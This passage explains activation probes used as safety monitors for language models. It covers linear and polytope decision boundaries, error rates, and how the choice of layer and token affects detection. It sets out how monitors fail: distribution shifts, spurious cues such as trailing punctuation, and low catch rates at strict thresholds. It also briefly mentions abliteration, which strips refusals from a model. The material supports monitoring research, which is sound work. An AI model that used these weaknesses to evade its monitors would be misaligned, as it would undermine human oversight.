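# Activation probes as safety monitors for language models, and the shapes of their decision boundaries

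## What a safety probe is and what its boundary divides

A safety probe is a small classifier that monitors a large language model. It takes numbers that the model computes while processing a request or writing an answer and turns them into a score. A higher score means the text more closely resembles the harmful examples in the probe's training data. Developers want such monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough. Google already runs probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

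The simplest probe divides the space of activations with one flat boundary and flags everything on one side. Researchers have since proposed other shapes, including polytopes (regions with several flat sides), cones and curved surfaces. A different shape matters only if it changes which harmful requests the monitor catches or how many harmless ones it stops.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two steps. First, an attention step brings information from the vectors of earlier tokens into each token's vector. Then a small neural network transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead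 of replacing it. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, but after some layers it differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token that might come next.

An activation (many papers write "hidden state") is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, each activation has 3,584 coordinates. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a 400-token prompt produces 32,000 activations. A single coordinate rarely means anything by itself, so it helps to picture each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

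### Why a probe costs so little

The model already computes these activations to answer, so a monitor that reuses them adds only its own arithmetic. A separate text classifier is usually a language model itself, and it must run the conversation through all of its own parameters.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compare how many arithmetic operations probes and text classifiers need. A linear probe on the last token needs about 2H, one multiplication and one addition for each of the H coordinates in an activation. A text classifier with P parameters needs about 2PL for a text of L tokens. When they monitored Qwen2.5-32B, the probe needed roughly 10,000 operations per conversation, while Qwen3Guard, a text classifier with four billion parameters, needed 3.4 trillion. Probes that use every token need a few million operations, still several hundred thousand times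 fewer than the classifier. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, likewise report a computational saving of six orders of magnitude.

A probe saves compute only when it reads activations from the model that is already answering. Guan and colleagues also obtained activations by replaying smaller models' conversations through the 32-billion-parameter model, and there the probe lost its compute advantage because each replay is a full run of a large model. A probe is also less portable than a text classifier. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on the geometry of one checkpoint (one saved version of the model's weights).

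### The linear probe and its half-space

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers were training classifiers on the internals of language networks by 2015, at first to find out whether a layer held information such as syntactic category or sentence length. Kramár and colleagues credit the linear probe to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio (2016). In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, the practice of reading and altering a model's internal representations, and applied it to safety questions such as whether a request is harmful.

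A linear probe gives an activation h the score

score(h) = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where d is the number of coordinates. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The monitor flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Many probes pass the score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. That changes the scale but not the order of the scores, so every threshold on the squeezed score corresponds to one on the raw score.

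In a made-up model whose activations have two coordinates, a probe might have w = (3, 4), b = −10 and τ = 0. An activation at (4, 2) scores 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, so the probe flags it. An activation at (1, 1) scores 3 + 4 − 10 = −3 and passes. The boundary is the set of points that score exactly 0, which is the straight line 3h₁ + 4h₂ = 10. The flagged half-space is the side of the line that w points toward. Dividing a score by the length of w, here 5, gives the distance to the line, so (4, 2) lies 2 units inside the flagged region and (1, 1) lies 0.6 units outside it. If the operator raises τ to 12, the line moves in the direction of w without turning, and (4, 2) now passes. In 3,584 dimensions the line becomes a hyperplane, but the arithmetic is the same.

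The example also shows that an activation can move far along a flat boundary without changing its score. Moving the safe point (1, 1) by a hundred steps of (4, −3) takes it to (401, −299), where its score is still −3. In a real model whose activations have 3,584 coordinates, an activation can move any distance in 3,583 independent directions without changing its score. The flagged region also has no far edge. A point at (40, 20) scores 190, although perhaps no text ever produced an activation near it.

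A more serious limit appears when harmful inputs lie on opposite sides of safe ones. Suppose one kind of harmful request sits at (4, 2), another at (−4, −2), and ordinary requests at (0, 0). No choice of w, b and τ can separate the harmful requests from the ordinary ones, because the score at the midpoint of two points is the average of their scores. If both harmful requests exceed the threshold, the ordinary requests between them do too. Researchers try to avoid such restrictions by combining several half-spaces into a polytope or bending the boundary into a cone.

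### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason for expecting a single flat boundary to work is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. The classic example is that the step from the word vector for "king" to the one for "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by treating an activation as the sum of one vector for each concept present. If that were exactly right and the concept vectors were distinct enough, a suitable w could make the probe's score depend on only one concept.

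*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features that a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as numbers that lie along a spiral. The weak form is hard to refute, and finding a direction for one concept in one model does not show that other concepts or models have one. The choice of labels also affects how well a linear probe works. The survey describes linear probes on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. They reached only 62 to 75% accuracy at classifying the piece on a square as black or white, but 99% when the labels were "my piece" and "your piece". A safety probe could fail for the same reason if the human category "harmful" does not match the distinctions the model represents.

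The best-known complication is that activations for the seven days of the week form a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) showed this, and found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to do arithmetic with days. Researchers now dispute whether the circle is continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an activation around it at an even pace in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states arranged in a ring. Adding a time of day to the prompt shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as a time of day did.

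Whichever reading is correct, the arrangement matters for a linear probe. Within the plane of the circle, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours, but no straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. A probe that also uses other dimensions may be able to separate them. The hypothesis does not settle whether different kinds of harmful request lie together or are scattered among safe ones, so this has to be tested by experiment.

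### Error rates and AUROC

Suppose a probe scores 110 test inputs, 10 unsafe and 100 safe. The scores are invented. The last two columns give the error rates if the monitor flags every input with that row's score or higher.

| Score | Unsafe inputs | Safe inputs | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 80% | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 20% | 4% |
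| 3 | 0 | 6 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 0% | 100% |

The false negative rate is the share of unsafe inputs that the monitor misses, and the false positive rate is the share of safe inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random unsafe input scores above a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has 10 unsafe inputs and 100 safe ones, which make 1,000 pairs. The two unsafe inputs with a score of 6 rank above all 100 safe ones, the six with a score of 4 rank above 96 each, and the two with a score of 2 rank above 90 each. The unsafe input therefore scores higher in 200 + 576 + 180 = 956 pairs, which gives an AUROC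 of 0.956.

An operator who can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of safe inputs has to set the threshold above 5, and the monitor then misses eight in ten unsafe inputs, even though this result looks excellent. Flagging scores of 4 and above catches eight in ten, but raises false alarms on 4% of safe inputs. When unsafe requests are rare, that rate makes most alarms false. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, a million requests produce 800 correct alarms and about 40,000 false ones, so about 2% of alarms are correct.

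Published results show the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. The mean AUROC exceeded 0.91 on test sets quite unlike the training data, but at a false positive rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. Language-model classifiers have the same problem, since the best one caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter and checking the conversations they flag more closely.

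Setting the threshold is a separate source of error. In Guan and colleagues' comparison, a linear probe on the average activation reached an AUROC of 0.982. They chose thresholds that gave false positive rates of 1% and 5% on a calibration set, but the rates on the test set were 3.9% and 19%. This is partly because the calibration set held only 51 safe responses, so each false alarm changed the measured rate by about 2 percentage points. But the two text classifiers, whose thresholds came from the same set, had false positive rates of 5.6% and 6.2% when the target was 5%.

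All such figures describe only the data they were measured on. A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers trained a probe on and the data they later use it on, such as longer prompts, another language, or a new kind of attack. A shift can make a monitor much less accurate without changing its AUROC. Suppose a new style of prompt adds 3 to every score in the table. The ranking stays the same, so AUROC stays at 0.956, but a monitor that flags scores of 4 or higher now flags every safe input.

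### Readable, used and reliably detected

Papers on probes often conflate three claims that need different evidence. A property is readable if a classifier can recover it from activations. The model uses the property if changing it in the activations changes the model's behavior. A probe detects the property reliably if its error rates stay low on new data.

Readability is the easiest of these to show. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a synthetic test in which a probe recovered a property well above chance, even though the property was random noise with no bearing on the network's task. Networks evidently carry information they do not need. A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label, so careful studies run a control task, in which they give words random labels and check that the probe does much worse. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that when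 a linear probe finds nothing, this shows only that no flat boundary works at that layer and token.

To show that a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a linear probe for the truth of a statement to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a longer vector in which few entries are active. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high in both flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many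 they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Over five repetitions with resampled data, the contrast between the first two groups was smaller, 10.5% against 5.9%. The experiment tested one probe on one model, with only two possible answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects, where some activations changed the model's count although probes could recover little about the count from them.

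A probe can flag harmful requests by a trace they leave in the model's activations, even if the model doesn't use that trace, as long as the two reliably occur together. The probe becomes unreliable if it has learned to detect something that accompanied harm only in the training data. One of McKenzie and colleagues' probes flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency". Prompt length can also make a probe unreliable. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts to fix this raised the training cost more than tenfold for similar results.

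## Choosing the activations and fitting a linear probe

To build a linear probe, a developer collects labelled safe and unsafe examples, chooses a layer and which tokens to read, and normalises the activations. The developer then fits the weights w and the constant b, and tests the probe on examples not used in fitting. Fitting can take less than a millisecond. The earlier choices can affect the error rates more than the fitting method does.

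### Collecting and splitting examples

Ideally, each harmful example is paired with a harmless one that matches it in every other respect. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) pairs a question about building an explosive device at home with the same question about a birdhouse. Developers often take harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another instead, so a probe can separate the two classes using any difference between the datasets, not just harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, took harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of 520 direct instructions, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and hardly any Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier that checked only the final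 punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before fitting anything.

The developer also has to split the data. Llorente-Saguer fitted each probe on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, used another 50 of each to choose the layer, and kept the rest for the final test. The activations had between 896 and 2,048 coordinates. With that many, a flat boundary can separate 200 points under almost any labeling, so perfect accuracy on the fitting examples is no evidence that a probe detects harm. Near-copies divided between the training and test data can also make the test unreliable, so *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) kept paired safe and unsafe versions of a prompt on the same side of the split.

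### Choosing the layer

The usual method is to fit a probe at each candidate layer and keep the layer that does best on validation data. *TRACE* (2026) does this with five-fold cross-validation. It divides the training responses into five parts, fits the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. This picked layer 20 in a Qwen model, 14 in a Llama model and 34 in an InternLM model. In repeat runs on the Qwen and Llama models with other random seeds, the chosen layers still scored within 0.25 percentage points of the best layer.

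Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) compared layers across models in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled question-and-answer pairs. Each classifier combined two half-spaces instead of using one. These are the mean accuracies over the categories, in per cent.

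| Layer | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-9B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.2 | 91.0 | 95.6 |
| 8 | 81.4 | 95.2 | 94.9 |
| 12 | 82.9 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
| 16 | 84.7 | 92.1 | 93.8 |
| 20 | 82.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| 24 | 87.5 | 91.0 | 95.1 |
| 26 | 88.0 | – | – |
| 28 | 89.0 | 96.4 | 95.1 |
| 30 | – | 98.5 | 93.4 |
| 32 | – | 97.2 | 94.2 |

Uehara and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the model matters more than the layer. They put the spread between layers at about 3 points and the spread between models at about 8. The best and worst layers differ by 2.8 points in the base model, which has had no instruction tuning, but by 7.8 and 7.5 points in the two instruction-tuned models. For those two models, a bad choice of layer reduces performance about as much as switching to a weaker model.

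Probes were more accurate on later layers in the instruction-tuned models. The rank correlation between depth and accuracy was 0.93 in the smaller model (p = 0.001) and 0.66 in the larger one (p = 0.053, just short of significance). The base model showed no trend (−0.21, p = 0.59). Uehara and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves safety information toward later layers. That may be right, but they tested only one base model. Accuracy in the larger instruction-tuned model also fell 4 points between layers 20 and 24 and rose 5 by layer 28, so the noise is not much smaller than the trend. Layer 30 of that model scored higher than layer 32, but they used layer 32 for their later experiments because they had already run some of them there.

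Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that the choice of layer matters more in some model families than in others. In small Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 models, linear probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.92 from the early layers onward, so almost any later layer would have worked. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the AUROC stayed below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20, then rose to about 0.97 at layer 22. A developer who picked a middle layer would have concluded that this model barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

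A monitor can also combine probes from every layer instead of relying on one. Sim and Park fitted a linear probe at every layer of nine instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, and combined the scores with a second logistic regression. The mean AUROC rose slightly, from 0.941 for the best single layer to 0.954 for the combination. The gain was larger at a false positive rate of 3%, where the combination caught 64% of unsafe prompts and the best single layer caught 56%.

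### Choosing the token

A prompt has one activation per token at each layer, but a probe takes a single vector. Many probes use the last token's activation, because attention can bring information from the whole prompt into it. Others pool the activations by averaging them or by max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens. If two tokens have the activations (1, 5) and (4, 2), max-pooling gives (4, 5), which isn't the activation of either token.

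The text around the prompt also affects how well a probe works. Chat software wraps a user's message in a template, a set of markers that show where each turn begins and ends, so the last token of the wrapped prompt is one of these markers. Llorente-Saguer compared several ways of reading activations from the same four instruction-tuned models. At a false positive rate of 1%, probes on the last token caught 69% of harmful prompts without the template and 91% with it. Max-pooling over the bare prompt caught 81%.

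*Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that a last-token probe can miss a harmful request that is disguised, for example as role play, even when the probe would score tokens near the request highly. It also reports that simple pooling does not solve this, because safe prompts contain high-scoring tokens too.

### Normalising the activations

Coordinates can differ greatly in scale. Sim and Park standardised theirs by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers must come from the training data alone and stay fixed afterwards, since they are part of the probe. *TRACE* selects its layers using unscaled activations. Scaling affects logistic regression because it usually includes a penalty on large weights, and a coordinate with small values needs a large weight to affect the score much. Without standardising, the penalty suppresses small-scale coordinates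 the most.

### Fitting the direction

The simplest fit uses only the average activation of each class. If μ_u is the mean of the unsafe examples and μ_s the mean of the safe ones, the probe is

w = μ_u − μ_s

b = −w·(μ_u + μ_s)/2

The vector w, called the mean-difference or difference-in-means direction, runs from the safe mean to the unsafe mean, and b places the boundary halfway between them.

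Logistic regression treats σ(w·h + b) as the probability that an example is unsafe, where σ is the sigmoid. It chooses w and b to minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where yᵢ is +1 for an unsafe example and −1 for a safe one. A term in the sum is close to zero if its example lies far on the correct side, and grows roughly in proportion to the distance if the example lies on the wrong side. Examples near the boundary or beyond it therefore shape the fit most, whereas every example counts equally toward a mean. The part with λ is the penalty, or regularisation. Without it, whenever some boundary separates the training examples perfectly, longer weight vectors always reduce the sum further and the fit never settles.

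*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the logistic direction can separate two classes better when the line between their means is not the best direction for telling them apart. This happens when coordinates are correlated within each class. The direction that corrects for correlation is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_u − μ_s)

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same Σ, no other direction does better, and logistic regression with little regularisation approaches it as the data grow. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, the formula reduces to the mean difference.

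In an invented example with two coordinates, the safe mean is (0, 0) and the unsafe mean is (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise with prompt length. The mean-difference direction is (2, 0), which ignores the second coordinate because its average is the same in both classes. The corrected direction is proportional to (5, −4). It subtracts a multiple of the second coordinate from the first, which removes much of the first coordinate's variation within each class because the two are correlated. If the activations are normally distributed, the mean-difference direction gives an AUROC of 0.92 and the corrected direction gives 0.99.

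Now suppose both probes run on new prompts where the two coordinates are no longer correlated. The mean-difference probe stays at 0.92, but the corrected one falls to 0.87 because subtracting the second coordinate now only adds noise.

A few hundred examples are too few to estimate the covariance matrix of real activations reliably, since with 3,584 coordinates it has 6.4 million distinct entries. Developers therefore add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal before inverting it, as *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) does in probes of how models handle conflicting instructions. Regularisation has a related effect in logistic regression. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, a very strong penalty makes the logistic direction match the mean difference, so λ controls how much the fit can rely on correlations in the training data.

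### Accuracy on a benchmark the probe has not seen

Sim and Park tested which fit still works when the data changes. At each layer they computed a logistic score and a class-mean score, which is the difference between an activation's distances to the two class means. Those distances are equal along the same flat boundary that the mean-difference formula gives. They summarised each score's changes across the layers in 13 numbers, such as its final value and the share of layers on the unsafe side, and trained a small logistic regression on the summary. Both versions therefore end in a fitted classifier but differ in how they score each layer.

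Sim and Park used seven safety benchmarks. Before comparing any methods, they classified BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as hard. These three contain real users' messages and human judgments, and the harm in them is often less obvious. In the held-out tests, Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh.

| Test | Class-mean score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the seven training benchmarks, AUROC | 0.883 | 0.950 |
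| Held-out benchmark, average over all seven, AUROC | 0.874 | 0.882 |
| Held-out benchmark, average over the three hard ones, AUROC | 0.837 | 0.825 |
| The same three, unsafe prompts caught at a 5% false positive rate | 37.5% | 33.8% |

Sim and Park also measured the gap between the average safe and unsafe scores in units of the spread within each class. From the training benchmarks to the hard held-out ones, the gap fell from 2.80 to 0.85 for the logistic score and from 1.05 to 0.96 for the class-mean score. On average, the logistic score kept 31% of its separation and the class-mean score kept 94.5%. This would be expected if the logistic fit relied on correlations specific to the training mixture, as in the invented example, but they did not test that explanation.

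Those percentages exaggerate the practical difference. The logistic score fell so much because it started so high, and the two methods differed by only 0.012 in AUROC on the hard held-out data. Which method did better also varied between benchmarks. In a simpler version that combined one score per layer, without the 13-number summaries, the mean-difference direction did much better than logistic regression on ToxicChat (0.877 against 0.799) and slightly better on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.906 against 0.900), but worse on BeaverTails (0.733 against 0.767). Logistic regression is clearly better for traffic that resembles the training data, while the mean difference is at least as good a choice for unfamiliar traffic. However, both methods caught fewer than two in five unsafe prompts in the hardest test.

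### Twelve models and 100 examples per class

Llorente-Saguer's study covered four model families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. For each family, it used a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, with weights edited to remove the tendency to refuse. All twelve had between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. The main experiments used max-pooling on bare prompts, because base models have no chat template.

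Besides the mean difference, the study fitted a direction w to maximise a smoothed version of AUROC. Starting from the mean difference, the method adjusts w to raise the average of σ(w·(x − x′)) over all pairs of a harmful activation x and a harmless activation x′. This term approaches 1 when the harmful activation scores much higher than the harmless one. The two directions ended up only 9 degrees apart on average. The fitted direction reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.975 and 71% for the mean difference.

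The study held three datasets out of the fitting. HarmBench and JailbreakBench contain harmful requests, and the portion of XSTest that the study used contains harmless requests that look harmful. (The abstract refers to three held-out harm benchmarks, but only two contain harmful requests.) When the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, the mean AUROC was 0.992 on unused AdvBench prompts, 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.962 on JailbreakBench. The drop from AdvBench to the other two was much steeper at a 1% false positive rate, where the probes caught 87% of the AdvBench prompts, 60% of HarmBench and 65% of JailbreakBench. The probes separated XSTest's harmless prompts from harmful ones somewhat better than they separated Alpaca's.

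Some text classifiers did better on the same test data. At a 1% false positive rate, WildGuard (seven billion parameters) caught 99.6% of harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 (eight billion) caught 93%. ShieldGemma (nine billion) caught only 30%, despite an AUROC of 0.939.

The probes worked almost as well on abliterated models, which no longer refuse harmful requests, as on ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Llorente-Saguer reports a difference in AUROC of at most 0.003, although the results for individual models show differences of up to 0.007. The activations of abliterated models therefore still contain information that a probe can use to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

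Directions often transferred between versions of a model. In three families, the base model's mean-difference direction lost at most 0.010 AUROC when Llorente-Saguer applied it to the instruction-tuned or abliterated version. The exception was Gemma-3, whose base and instruction-tuned directions were 73 degrees apart. On the instruction-tuned model, the base direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts. Refitting the direction on that model raised the share to 75%.

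The study also tested larger Qwen3.5 models. In the instruction-tuned versions, the mean-difference probe caught 82% of harmful prompts at 0.8 billion parameters, 87% at 2 billion, 91% at 4 billion and 89% at 9 billion, again at a 1% false positive rate. The AUROC was 0.987 in the smallest model, which left little room for improvement. All the prompts were single requests in English, without disguises or adversarial wording, so none of these figures measure how well the probes would detect harmful prompts from a determined attacker.

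### Why there is no single "harmfulness direction"

A direction that is enough to separate safe from unsafe concepts may not be the only one that works, although papers often refer to *the* direction for harmfulness in a model. For example, *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) looks for the layer that best separates safe from unsafe concepts and concludes that a single direction there is enough.

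Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to the same wrapped prompts in the four instruction-tuned models, once with max-pooling and once on the last token. The two directions averaged 73 degrees apart at the layer chosen for max-pooling and 75 at the layer chosen for the last token. Two unrelated directions in such a space would be nearly 90 degrees apart. Each direction nevertheless separated harmful from harmless prompts well on the activations used to fit the other, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

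Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the activations, by subtracting each activation's component along it, and fitted new probes. On max-pooled activations, the AUROC changed by at most 0.020. On last-token activations, it fell by between 0.19 and 0.40. Llorente-Saguer takes this fall as evidence that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction for each way of reading the activations. But much of the fall is a mathematical consequence of the removal. The direction runs between the class means of the last-token activations, so removing it gives the two classes the same mean, and every linear score then has the same average for harmful and harmless fitting examples. The max-pooling result does not have this problem, and it shows that a probe can work without the last-token direction.

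Arditi and colleagues (2024) called the last-token direction the refusal direction, because removing it from a model's activations made the model stop refusing. They computed it as the same mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts. A large angle between a "harmfulness direction" and a "refusal direction" may therefore reflect two separate concepts in the model, or only two ways of reading its activations. Llorente-Saguer, whose measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations, says that a probe identifies a direction specific to one extraction method.

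The wording of the training prompts can change a direction just as much. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied mean-difference directions for whether a prompt looks like a test of the model, a different concept from harm. Noël put the same task texts inside different wordings that suggested either a test or ordinary use, and compared the resulting directions in ten models. Two directions fitted with the same wording on different tasks were about 2 degrees apart, while directions fitted with different wordings were about 68 degrees apart on average. Details that papers often leave out, such as which tokens to drop before averaging and whether to shorten long prompts, accounted for more of the variation in scores than any other single factor Noël measured. A published direction is therefore hard to reproduce or compare without the exact prompts, template,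 token rule and layer.

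## Combining several half-spaces into a polytope

A linear probe uses one direction to detect every kind of harm, from self-harm to financial crime. If those categories correspond to different directions in activation space, the probe's direction is a compromise between them. A polytope monitor uses several flat boundaries and flags any input that crosses at least one.

### The cost of averaging

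An example with invented numbers shows how much a compromise could reduce detection. Suppose n harm categories have directions at right angles to one another. Activations for safe inputs are centered on the origin, those for harmful requests are centered 3 units out along their own category's direction, and both vary at random with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe along the average of the n directions, rescaled to length 1, gives harmful requests an average score of 3/√n, which is 2.12 for two categories and 0.67 for twenty. At a false positive rate of 5%, this probe catches 68% of harmful requests with two categories but only about one in six with twenty.

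Twenty separate probes would each keep the full score of 3. But a safe input would then have twenty chances to cross a boundary, so each threshold has to rise from 1.64 to 2.80 to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. Even with these higher thresholds, the twenty probes together catch about 60% of unsafe inputs, so the extra boundaries still help a great deal in this example.

The directions for real harm categories partly align. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports a harmfulness direction for each of several risk categories. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the others, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If every pair among the illustration's twenty categories were that similar, the averaged probe would score 2.36 instead of 0.67, and separate boundaries would lose most of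 their advantage.

The differences between categories seem to be real. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal directions fitted on different small samples from the same category, each with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, typically had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. The similarity was lower between categories. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) describes what remains of a category's direction after the general harm direction is removed. Adding this remainder to the activations of a harmless instruction made the instruction register as harmful for some categories but had little effect for others.

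Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They fitted 55 linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each narrow type of harm, and flagged a prompt if any probe did, which makes the safe region a polytope with 55 facets. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of the 55 weight vectors, so the facets were nearly parallel. However, each probe was trained on only 10 harmful prompts, with 10 Alpaca prompts as the safe baseline. The facets may be nearly parallel because the probes all learned to tell Alpaca from the harmful dataset. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources, but the combined classifier averaged 65% on other datasets.

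### The safe set and the concept encoder

The best-known method of this kind is the Safety Polytope, or SaP, which Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They start from decision problems in which an agent has to keep several costs within fixed budgets, and treat each safety requirement on a model's text as one such limit. An input is safe if its feature vector f satisfies all K conditions

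φ_k·f ≤ ξ_k, for k = 1, …, K

where the vector φ_k gives the orientation of facet k and the number ξ_k its position. Each condition is a linear probe with the score s_k = φ_k·f − ξ_k, and the monitor flags the input if the largest of the K scores is above zero.

Two facets are enough to classify the earlier example that no linear probe could, with harmful requests at (4, 2) and (−4, −2) and ordinary ones at (0, 0). Each harmful request breaks one of the conditions 3h₁ + 4h₂ ≤ 10 and −3h₁ − 4h₂ ≤ 10, while the ordinary requests satisfy both. However, a polytope treats every point between two safe points as safe, so it cannot exclude a pocket of harmful requests surrounded by safe ones.

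In SaP, f is not the activation itself. A "concept encoder" first computes

f = ReLU(Wh + c)

where W and c are learned and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The encoder turns an activation of 1,536 coordinates (in Qwen2-1.5B) or 4,096 (in Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B) into 16,384 features, and a penalty in training keeps most of them inactive. Chen and colleagues borrowed the idea from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), to pull apart unrelated concepts that share a coordinate. But a sparse autoencoder also has a decoder that must reconstruct the activation from the features. SaP has none, so its encoder is free to discard whatever does not help the facets.

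### Fitting the facets

The training examples are labeled only "safe" or "unsafe". A safe example has to satisfy every facet, so violating one is enough to make an example unsafe, and the method has to choose which facet to assign each unsafe example to. SaP adapts an earlier algorithm, the Convex Polytope Machine, which picks the facet that the example violates most.

This assignment can send nearly every example to the same facet. SaP therefore measures how evenly the unsafe examples are spread across facets, using the entropy −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, where p_k is the share assigned to facet k. While the entropy is below a target, the algorithm picks unsafe examples at random and tries moving each to another facet that the example also violates, keeping the move if the entropy rises. The target for K facets is ½ log₂ K, which an even split over √K of them would reach. With 50 facets, an even split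 over about seven is enough, so many facets can go unused. Chen and colleagues found that many facets rarely activated on the training data.

With the assignments fixed, training minimises

Σ_safe Σ_k [κ + s_k]₊ + Σ_unsafe [κ − s_z]₊ + λ_f‖f‖₁² + λ_φ‖φ‖²

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, z is the facet assigned to the unsafe example, and κ is a margin. Suppose κ = 1 and there are two facets. A safe example with scores of −3 and −0.4 adds nothing for facet 1, which it clears by more than the margin, and 0.6 for facet 2. An unsafe example assigned to facet 1 with a score of 0.3 adds 0.7, because it is over the boundary but within the margin. Its score on facet 2 has no effect. The λ_f term is the penalty that keeps the features sparse, and the λ_φ term discourages large weights.

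The margin κ needs tuning. In the tests against attacks, Chen and colleagues set κ to 5 for Ministral, 30 for Qwen2 and 60 for Llama2. For BeaverTails, they chose a separate margin for each harm category in each model, from 0.5 to 20.

### Moving an activation back into the safe set

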